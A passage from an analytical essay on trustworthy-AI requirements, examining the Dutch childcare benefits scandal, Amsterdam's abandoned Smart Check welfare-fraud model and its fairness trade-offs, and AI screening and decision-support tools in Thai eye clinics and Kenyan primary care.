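The researchers also compared 600 childcare files that the model had selected with 600 that officials had checked because the benefit was large. Officials did not treat the parents selected by the model more harshly. When a parent had not fully answered a request for documents, officials sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases, against 14 of 197 in the comparison group. Most of these parents in both groups lost money without getting a reminder. The researchers did not examine whether the model had been right to select anyone, but their findings fit the view that families were ruined mainly by what officials did after selecting them, regardless of how they were selected.

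The discrimination is still just as serious, because the model violated foreign parents' right to equal treatment even when they passed the check and lost nothing. Amsterdam later tried to build a welfare-fraud model that avoided such bias.

Whether the repayment rule breached the requirements depends on what "system" means. If it means only the software, the requirements do not cover the rule, and a model that met all of them could still have flagged families who then faced the same rule. If it also includes the decisions that follow a score, the lack of working redress was a breach, and the worst one. This broader reading is closer to the EU group's, but it makes compliance depend on judges and lawmakers, whom no software team controls.

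### Can a good outcome occur without them?

In the benefits office, several requirements would probably have prevented serious harm. Elsewhere, people sometimes do well without them.

The best counterexample concerns explainability. In "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that explanations have never been a requirement in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. They were right to use both drugs because the drugs helped. London added that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation is a weaker reason for trust than careful testing of results. If a hospital chose a less accurate diagnostic system because its results were easier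 to explain, more diagnoses would be missed.

One reply is that testing can miss errors that an explanation would reveal. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models trained on hospital records that had rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did well in the data because hospitals had treated them more intensively, so a hospital that trusted the score might have sent them home. The researchers caught the error because they could read the rules that one of the models had produced. London's argument still holds, since he asks for proof that a system works in the use doctors intend for it, and past records don't provide that proof. But being able to inspect the model matters more when nobody can run a proper trial.

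A stronger reply is that explanations serve a different purpose in a benefits office than in medicine. A patient usually wants the same thing as her doctor, and she can refuse the treatment. A parent facing a demand for €9,000 cannot refuse, and she needs to know the grounds to contest it. Simion and Kelp's contrast between credit scoring and diagnosis rests on a similar idea. The benefits office also had no independent way to test its results, as a doctor can by seeing whether a patient recovers, because its own officials decided which applications were "incorrect".

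Even here, parents mainly needed an explanation of the decision rather than of the model, and the office could have given one without any insight into the algorithm. If the office had told the mother that she scored 0.87 because of her low income and the distance to the nursery, she would still not have known that €400 was missing. The EU group's guidelines partly allow for this by accepting other measures where a model's workings are opaque, such as keeping records that an auditor can follow. When officials take money from people, an explanation of the decision seems necessary. An explanation of the model is useful to auditors looking for discrimination, but they could also find much of it by comparing scores across groups.

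The other requirements are also more necessary for some systems than for others. Human oversight of each decision is not always necessary, since airbags save lives even though nobody can override one in the milliseconds before it inflates. Oversight matters more where officials have to weigh circumstances that a rule does not cover, although experiments suggest that human reviewers often fail to correct a machine's mistakes. A flood-warning system that uses no personal data needs hardly any privacy protection. Some robustness is harder to do without, but a crude system can still help if people treat its output as a hint and its mistakes do little harm.

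Non-discrimination is necessary almost by definition, because an outcome that violates someone's rights is not human-centred. There is stronger evidence that redress is necessary, at least wherever an authority can impose a serious loss. Any system that handles hundreds of thousands of families will make mistakes about some of them, however accurate or fair it is, and without redress those families have no way to undo the loss. Something else could occasionally replace redress, such as an office that finds and corrects all its own mistakes, but the Dutch benefits office did not come close to doing that.

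## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: built to the guidance, then abandoned

Amsterdam began designing a welfare-fraud model called Smart Check in 2019, as the childcare benefits scandal was coming to light. Officials wanted to show that a government could check benefit applications with an algorithm and still treat people fairly. They took most of the precautions that guidance on trustworthy AI recommends. They tried the model on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

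The city also let outsiders examine its work. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained the code and documents and interviewed people on both sides. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains their story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis behind it. Privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so they wrote tests that the city ran on its own data, and the city gave them only the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figures.

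### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and passes doubtful ones to an investigator. The investigator can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and her money may be delayed in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to the city and a former fraud investigator, said that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped a model could take over the first reading, send fewer people to the investigators and pick out more of the applications that contained errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

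The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, and sometimes from pairs of them, so staff could see what pushed a score up or down. Smart Check used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity because people of different backgrounds tend to live in different districts. The model flagged an application as worth investigating if it scored above 0.56.

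The training data, about 3,400 past investigations, had two problems. The city admitted that its staff had used some judgement in labelling a case "investigation-worthy", so the model could learn any prejudice in those judgements. Also, more than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

The city put several safeguards in place for the model. It listed Smart Check in the public Algorithm Register, where the entry, titled *Researchworthiness* (an automatic translation of a Dutch word for "worth investigating"), records assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights, among others. One employee checked each flagged application, another investigated it if necessary, and a third made the decision. Staff had training and written instructions meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's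 output without enough scrutiny. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) describes a checklist of six questions for the first employee, such as whether the three most important data points gave a clear sign of a problem.

The application form told people about the algorithm and let them refuse to have it process their data. Nobody refused. Applicants may not have minded, but someone who needs money for rent may also worry that refusing will look suspicious. Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden, could not determine from the published documents whether the city told applicants why the model had flagged them. Under Dutch case law, an authority should be able to explain that.

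### From the first test to the live pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, which came in May 2022, showed that the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Leaving these characteristics out of the model's 15 features had not prevented the disparities.

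The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, wrongly investigating women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted when the model learned. Among cases that had been worth investigating, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants, and they did the reverse for the other cases. Suppose there were 100 cases from each group, and 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones had been worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups come to about 50. With the opposite weights on the remaining cases, the model learns from data in which nationality makes no difference to whether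 a case was worth investigating.

This is the right correction if the original difference came from prejudiced investigators. If it came from something real, such as forms that newcomers find harder to fill in, the correction hides a pattern that will recur in new applications. The Dutch human rights institute's guidance, *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2026), warns that technical corrections of this kind are often ineffective and can make discrimination worse, because they usually ignore its cause. The guidance is general and was published too late to inform Smart Check.

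On the old applications, however, reweighting appeared to work. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The gap between men and women remained, and Lighthouse later found that the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, had widened. The city decided to go ahead with a live pilot.

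Sources disagree about the pilot's dates. Lighthouse gives June to August 2023, the register gives April to July, and Çapkurt, citing the city's final evaluation, gives April to August. According to Çapkurt, the model assessed 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Investigations rose when they were supposed to fall. According to Lighthouse's analysis, an application flagged by Smart Check was hardly more likely to need investigating than one flagged by a caseworker.

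Investigations probably rose because the model had learned from data in which half the cases were problems. Such a model gives ordinary applicants scores that are too high, so a threshold of 0.56 flags too many of them. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse found the reversal of the bias harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of all applicants were women, a 22% difference would mean that roughly 110 women and 90 men were wrongly flagged. An unbiased model would produce a gap of that size about one time in six.

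The city's own final evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, it found that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, but could not establish whether the model discriminated. Çapkurt likewise reports that the model selected applications more effectively than staff. She is also vice-chair of the city's personal data commission, which had approved the project. The accounts may rest on different comparisons, and they disagree on whether caseworkers assessed the same applications as the model during the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center story they did, but according to Lighthouse's analysis the model replaced them entirely, which would have left nothing to compare it with.

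Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Several measures of fairness

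Whether Smart Check was fair depends partly on the measure of fairness. Lighthouse published enough figures on the first model, before reweighting, to reconstruct its results per 100 Dutch and per 100 non-Dutch applicants. The model flagged 34.58 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 13.70 wrongly and 20.88 rightly. The 13.70 were 25.86% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, so that group made up about 53 of every 100. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

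| Per 100 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 20.9 | 35.4 |
| Wrongly flagged | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Missed by the model | 26.1 | 24.3 |
| Rightly left alone | 39.3 | 22.6 |

The base rate is the share of applications that were worth investigating, whether they were flagged or missed. It was 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Both figures are far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged, so the test data evidently contained an unusual number of problem cases. The base rates also depend on officials' judgement of what counted as a problem. For both reasons, they are weak evidence of how often either group normally makes mistakes.

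Each measure of fairness compares different cells of the table.

| Measure | What it tells us | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How many of all applicants the model flags; "statistical parity" means equal shares | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | How many of all applicants it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | How many of those with nothing to investigate it flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |
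| False discovery rate (FDR) | How many of those it flags have nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | How many of the applications worth investigating it finds | 44.4% | 59.2% |

The model's false positive rate was much higher for non-Dutch applicants. It flagged 44% of those whose applications were in order, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants in the same position. But its false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag against one of them was more likely to be mistaken.

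A better choice of model cannot always remove such conflicts. If p is the base rate, the measures are related by

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR

The first factor is the number of people worth investigating divided by the number who are not. The second is the number of wrongful flags divided by the number of rightful ones. The third is the number of rightful flags divided by the number of people worth investigating. Multiplying them cancels the shared terms and leaves wrongful flags divided by people not worth investigating, which is the false positive rate. For Dutch applicants this gives 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259, and for the others 1.482 × 0.5 × 0.592 = 0.439.

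If the developers gave both groups the same false discovery rate (33.3%) and the same true positive rate (59.2%), the first factor would still be 0.888 for one group and 1.482 for the other, so their false positive rates would be 26% and 44%. When base rates differ, all three measures can be equal across the groups only if the model never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone at all.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of wrongful investigations. It considered the false discovery rate too concerned with efficiency. This choice is reasonable, but it can leave honest non-Dutch applicants at greater risk of being wrongly flagged than honest Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 out of every 100 applicants in both groups, it would have met the city's criterion exactly. Yet it would have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch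 applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate.

Lighthouse overstates the trade-off when it writes that, if base rates differ, reducing bias in the false positive rate will "invariably" increase bias in the false discovery rate, in statistical parity or in both. The formula rules out perfect equality on every measure, but all the gaps can still narrow at once. If a more accurate model made half as many mistakes of each kind in both groups, the gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 percentage points to 9, the gap in false discovery rates from 6 to 1, and the gap in the share flagged from 18 to 16. Reweighting instead mostly moved mistakes between groups, and Lighthouse found that the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially as the gap in false positive rates shrank.

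So the formula does not make the fairness requirement impossible to meet. Under the EU group's guidelines, an organisation should avoid unfair bias but need not equalise every statistic, and someone has to decide which inequalities are unfair. Dutch law also has no threshold that applies to every case, according to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens. If an apparently neutral feature puts one group at a disadvantage, the organisation must show that using it is a suitable, necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. Where the statistics are uncertain, the College advises leaving the feature out. If the organisation cannot remove an unjustified imbalance, it may not use the algorithm.

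Amsterdam's data scientists could calculate the consequences of each definition, but they had no special authority to choose between them. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained that questions such as what bias is and when profiling is justified belong to politics or ethics. Yet the council first heard of the project in March 2023, years after the city began working on it, and nobody asked it to vote on the pilot.

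### The Participation Council

Officials had presented Smart Check much earlier, in the autumn of 2021, to Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare. Its members, up to 15 in all, included representatives of interest groups and benefit recipients, the people with the most at stake. Officials answered questions about the data, the features and the tests for bias. The consultation was early and serious compared with most AI projects, and it took place while the developers could still change the design.

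Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, recalled that all the members were against the model. Two more meetings did not change their minds, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the experiment. The council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also considered some features, especially age, discriminatory, and objected to the city's use of algorithms on personal data without transparency or democratic control.

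The developers took some of this advice. They reduced the number of features and removed those the council had identified as potentially discriminatory, including age. They also took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. But they did not accept the main recommendation. The council could improve Smart Check but had no power to stop it. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte had all given their approval, and the pilot went ahead a year later.

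According to openresearch.amsterdam, this shows that citizens played a "crucial role". They did influence the design, but they had no comparable influence on whether there should be a model at all, which was the question they felt most strongly about. The EU group's guidelines recommend consulting the people a system may affect, and the city did so, but the guidelines do not require anyone to accept those people's views. The human in command who decides whether to use the system can be an official who wants it.

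Giving such a council a veto has drawbacks. Its members were unelected and did not represent taxpayers, or future applicants who might have escaped a needless investigation. De Koning doubted that they would ever have supported the project, because they were so afraid of another scandal. A veto in March 2022 would also have come before the tests that revealed the caseworkers' bias. But the city had options between a veto and advice that officials could set aside. For example, it could have presented the council's objection to elected politicians and let them vote before the pilot began.

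The city government abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city said it would consult organisations that represent people on welfare until it had a replacement. The decision does not connect the abolition to Smart Check.

### Why the project failed, and whether it did

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* claims that Amsterdam followed every piece of advice for responsible AI, but the system still failed. If that were right, Smart Check would be strong evidence that the requirements are not sufficient. The people involved draw quite different lessons from the project.

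Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, agrees that the city used every tool available, but thinks it used them on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He argues that a government should not use data about past behaviour to judge what citizens will do next, and should be especially reluctant to experiment on people who depend on welfare. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied. His objection is the argument from purpose, applied to a real system whose aim is disputed but lawful. The Netherlands' highest court for social security accepts risk profiling as a way to fight misuse of benefits.

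De Zwart also warned that reweighting would fix only the biases the city had thought to test for. A model that treats migrants fairly on average may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in one part of the city. Such biases are hard to find because the groups are so small. Five yes-or-no characteristics would divide 1,582 applicants into 32 groups averaging about 50 people and 13 flags each. Amnesty International (2023) concluded from experience with such systems that developing one without bias or discrimination is almost impossible.

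That is a strong argument against anyone who promises a bias-free model, but a weaker one for going back to caseworkers, whose treatment of migrant women in one district is no easier to check. De Zwart's objection to the purpose must also be weighed against what the city hoped to achieve for applicants. If the model had sent fewer honest people to the investigators, it would have spared them a distressing experience, and some might have been glad of it. But the Participation Council's members, who knew that experience better than most, were not persuaded.

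One can also regard the requirements as a success if they are judged by whether they keep a bad system from spreading. The city tested the model before it could harm anyone, tested it again in use, published what it was doing, and stopped within months when the results were poor. The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, had run its own model for years without studying the results as a whole. In Amsterdam, the algorithm brought extra scrutiny to at most 408 people, and staff checked each flag before an investigation began.

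But although the requirements gave the city the information it needed, stopping Smart Check was a political decision. The project manager saw the same results as the alderman, Groot Wassink, and wanted to carry on. Groot Wassink wanted to stop, and later told the council that he would have found it very hard to defend a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that critics would have been right to attack him. A city with less vivid memories of the childcare scandal, or with a bolder alderman, might have continued despite the same evidence.

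The biggest problem with Lighthouse's summary is that the model never met the fairness requirement, at least by the city's own definition. It appeared to before the pilot, because the reweighted model had passed the test for nationality on old applications, but it failed in use. It probably fell short on technical robustness as well, since the threshold did not suit the people it was applied to. Smart Check therefore shows that an organisation can take the recommended steps, in good faith and at some expense, and still not meet the requirement they are supposed to secure. This is more worrying than the usual complaint about box-ticking, because officials in Amsterdam were doing more than ticking boxes. But the case does not show that a system can meet all seven requirements and still have a bad outcome.

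It is also unclear whether the pilot left applicants worse off than the caseworkers would have. The caseworkers had wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals more often, and the model erred in the same direction during the pilot, but it is not known which was more biased.

When the city stopped the model, it also chose to return to a process it knew to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this the hardest part of the decision to accept. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than people, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers. One reason is that a model applies the same mistake to every applicant, while caseworkers vary. Another is that a citizen may find it easier to argue with a person than with a score. But neither reason justifies leaving the caseworkers' bias alone.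 When Van der Vliet was asked about discrimination in the existing process, she said her group had always complained of it.

The alderman stopped Smart Check because he could not exclude bias with certainty, a standard that no process could meet. In October 2023 the city's court of audit had recommended that the executive discuss with the city council how much certainty it should seek when ruling out bias. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive accepted the recommendation and agreed that human bias is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. It promised proposals for the first half of 2024, but by then the alderman had stopped the project. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever exclude bias with certainty, and that the real question is how much bias is acceptable and how to keep it as low as possible. Rotterdam stopped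 developing an improved model for re-examining people on benefits for a similar reason. According to the Algorithm Register's *reexamining benefit recipients* entry, it could not rule out that some of the data were related to nationality or origin.

Amsterdam did not apply this standard to its staff. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the council from 2024, lists the protections against bias in the handling of welfare applications. A second employee checks every decision, staff do not ask about religion or origin, and they can take a course on working without prejudice. None of these would reveal a pattern across thousands of applications, as the test of the caseworkers had. The draft contains a note to its writers that they might still refer to the analysis from the Smart Check pilot. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare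 process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

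## Clinics in Thailand and Kenya: what an accurate model needs around it

Amsterdam's model did well on old applications and badly on new ones. Medical AI can likewise perform worse outside the laboratory. Even when it stays accurate, it may do patients little good, because a correct result alone doesn't cure them. Researchers have studied AI systems in eye clinics in Thailand and primary care clinics in Kenya, and they recorded both successes and setbacks in each country.

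### Google's eye-screening model in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, but early treatment can often prevent this. In 2020 Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, or about one for every 22,500. The health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere.

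Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that most nurses could tell when a retina looked abnormal but not how severe the disease was. The nurses typically emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist usually replied one or two weeks later. The process could take up to ten weeks, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020).

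Google's model could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes. It detected signs of diabetic retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy, which Google's team called "human specialist level". *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) had compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme, all clear enough to grade.

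Beede, a researcher at Google, and her colleagues visited 11 clinics over eight months to watch nurses use the model and interview them. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images as unreadable. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to give no result when an image was too poor, a sensible precaution against missing disease.

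Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hardest on people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses saw no disease in the rejected images and thought the trip was unnecessary, so they spent time retaking or editing the images. The system also had to upload every image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said her patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

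When the system worked, it sped up screening. Nurses could immediately refer patients who showed signs of disease, and some hoped the results would persuade doctors who dismissed their judgement. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. Patients cared more about how the visit went than about whether a person or a machine read the image.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes the team's first remedy, a change in procedure. Eye specialists began reviewing unreadable images together with the patient's medical records, so that people travelled only if they needed to. This spared patients worry and missed work, but it also took up specialists' time, which was already scarce in Thailand.

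### The later trial and the programme today

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the model on 7,651 patients in nine Thai primary care clinics. The model detected 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening retinopathy (its sensitivity), while regional specialists who read the same images as a safeguard detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without it (their specificity). The model was therefore at least as accurate as the specialists when screening patients in ordinary clinics.

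The trial mainly tested how well the model read images. It ended in March 2020, a month before Beede and colleagues published their paper, so it did not test a system that Google had redesigned in response. The clinics referred 2,412 patients, almost a third of the total, some of them because of unreadable images or poor eyesight. The outcome for those patients then depended on whether they saw a specialist and got treatment.

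The ophthalmologists Yuan and Lee (2022) raised this point in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial. They described several of the system's advantages as "implied but unproven", including that patients who get an immediate result are more likely to follow up a referral. They added that even if more patients did follow up, specialist care might not be available. In their view, success depends on whether the local health system has the means to improve people's health, which the model's accuracy does not determine.

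Google has since moved from research to licensing. In October 2024 it announced that three partner companies would seek regulatory approval for the model in India and Thailand and aim for six million free screenings over ten years. Jackie Wang (2025), Google's country director, puts Thailand's share at about a million in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*. Thailand has about six million people with diabetes, so screening 60% of them would take 3.6 million screenings a year. The partnership would supply about 100,000 a year, or less than 3% of that. This could still help many people in places with no specialist, but the target is for screenings, which are easier to deliver than treatment. The health ministry has also registered a study, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, to compare AI screening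 with screening by health workers.

### An AI safety check in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and treat everything from coughs to chest pain. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that sends each part of the officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as she completes it. The model returns a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red alert for something that could endanger the patient. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but she can then ignore it.

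*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the tool. Penda randomly gave about half the officers in each of 15 clinics access to it, so 57 officers had the tool and 49 did not. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

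Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. This is a large gain for a piece of software, but reviewers still found a treatment error in almost half of the visits. Two doctors reviewing the same visit often disagreed on whether it contained an error.

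These results come from March and April 2025, after Penda began coaching staff to use the tool. During the first month, officers had only some initial training.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction once coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not statistically significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not statistically significant) | 12.7% |

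At the start, officers with the tool ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved. The rate was similar among officers without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. So the alerts were making little difference, although Penda's staff judged them generally sound. When Penda's team watched officers at work, they found that the tool had become slow to respond because so many officers were using it at once. Some officers also wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, too late for an alert to help.

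Penda rewrote the software so that it responded in under three seconds on average. It appointed an experienced user in each clinic to coach the others, asked officers to write their notes during the visit, and told each officer how they compared with colleagues at resolving red alerts. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The study does not show how much of the drop came from coaching, because the software got faster at about the same time and officers were also getting used to it. The choice of tests did not improve further.

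During the first month, an officer with access to AI Consult saw an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The software produced several red alerts recommending that she reassess the infant's breathing and give oxygen. Red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and nobody knows whether she saw them. The infant died, and Penda's reviewers thought following the alerts might have prevented the death.

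OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff co-authored the paper and took part in the analysis. The company also selected the doctors who rated the visits. These doctors did not know which officers had the tool, which was a good but incomplete protection against bias. They saw only the notes, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so the doctors may have mistaken better record-keeping for better care.

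### Whether patients got healthier

Korom and colleagues found no clear improvement in patients' health. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain the difference, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients.

Patients' reports are also an imperfect guide to the quality of their care. Patients whose officer had prescribed inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Perhaps they had wanted an antibiotic and were satisfied when they got one. A clinic that tried only to satisfy its patients might therefore treat them worse.

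A smaller but more rigorous test of patients' health began four days after the study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients in Penda's 16 clinics. The researchers lost touch with only about 1% of them. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial.

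The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. It happened to 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

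The trial confirmed that officers with the tool recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Six Kenyan family doctors did the rating this time, which makes the earlier finding more credible. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice in full in only 20% of these cases and in part in another 57%. The doctors thought the officer's decision whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of them.

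So the tool was still helping less than it could have. The trial, unlike the earlier study, offered officers no incentive to use it. But ignored advice is only one possible reason for the disappointing result. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, and only 2% of patients had a treatment failure, so even perfect notes could not have prevented many. Some officers in the control group may also have learned from the tool in the earlier study, in which users made fewer serious mistakes over the weeks. Agweyu and colleagues warn that prolonged reliance on the tool could instead erode clinicians' skills.

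Patients may have gained a little in other ways. The model cost about four US cents per patient to run, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Satisfaction was the same in both groups.

### From a correct result to a benefit

A model's measured accuracy depends on the data used to test it, so it can change with the camera, the lighting or the patients, even if the model stays the same. It also depends on which cases the researchers count. Suppose a model detects 90% of diseased eyes in readable pictures, but cannot read the pictures of a fifth of the people with the disease. If none of those people goes to a specialist, the model has helped to find only 72% of the people with the disease (0.9 × 0.8).

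Benefit depends on everything that has to happen after the result as well. In a screening programme, roughly:

people treated in time = people with the disease × sensitivity × share who reach a hospital × share of those treated in time

In an illustrative example, a programme screens 10,000 people, 500 of whom have an eye disease that will blind them without treatment. The model's sensitivity is 90%, so it finds 450 of them. Only 40% of those can afford the journey and the day off work, so 180 reach the hospital. The hospital treats half of them in time, which is 90 of the original 500, despite the excellent test.

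| Illustrative programme | Found | Reach the hospital | Treated in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, 40% reach the hospital | 450 | 180 | 90 |
| Sensitivity 100%, 40% reach the hospital | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Sensitivity 90%, 80% reach the hospital | 450 | 360 | 180 |
| Sensitivity 70%, 80% reach the hospital | 350 | 280 | 140 |

A perfect model would add only ten people. Free transport that doubled attendance would add 90, if the hospital could keep up, and even a mediocre model with free transport would do better than a perfect one without it. False alarms make it harder for the hospital to keep up. A test with 95% specificity would also flag 475 of the 9,500 people who don't have the disease, and they would compete with the 450 correctly flagged for the same appointments.

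In practice, the share of people who follow up a referral can be as low as in the example, or lower. *Planning an artificial intelligence diabetic retinopathy screening program* cites a US clinic for low-income patients where 18% of those referred got eye care before the clinic introduced automated screening, and 55% did afterwards. This is only one clinic, but the result suggests that AI can sometimes strengthen the later steps too, perhaps because patients take a referral more seriously when they get it on the spot. The effect is plausible, though Yuan and Lee were right that the Thai trial had not proved it.

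Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started him on medication. Without the specialist, the alert would have given his parents little more than a diagnosis.

### Does the robustness requirement already cover this?

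A defender of the EU group's guidelines could say that none of this is new, because the group's idea of robustness already covers the setting of use and the need for a fallback. A model that gives no result for a fifth of the pictures taken in the clinics that use it would then not be reliable there, and sending patients to another clinic would be a poor fallback. Google would simply not have met one of the requirements yet, so the Thai clinics would not be evidence about whether the requirements are sufficient.

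The defender is right about the rejected images, the slow connections in Thailand and the slow alerts in Nairobi. Providers and deployers can test for such problems, and the guidelines give them good reason to test in real clinics before relying on a laboratory result. But regulators have not always asked for this. According to the MIT Technology Review article, approval rules in the United States and Europe in 2020 focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require an AI system to improve patients' health. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

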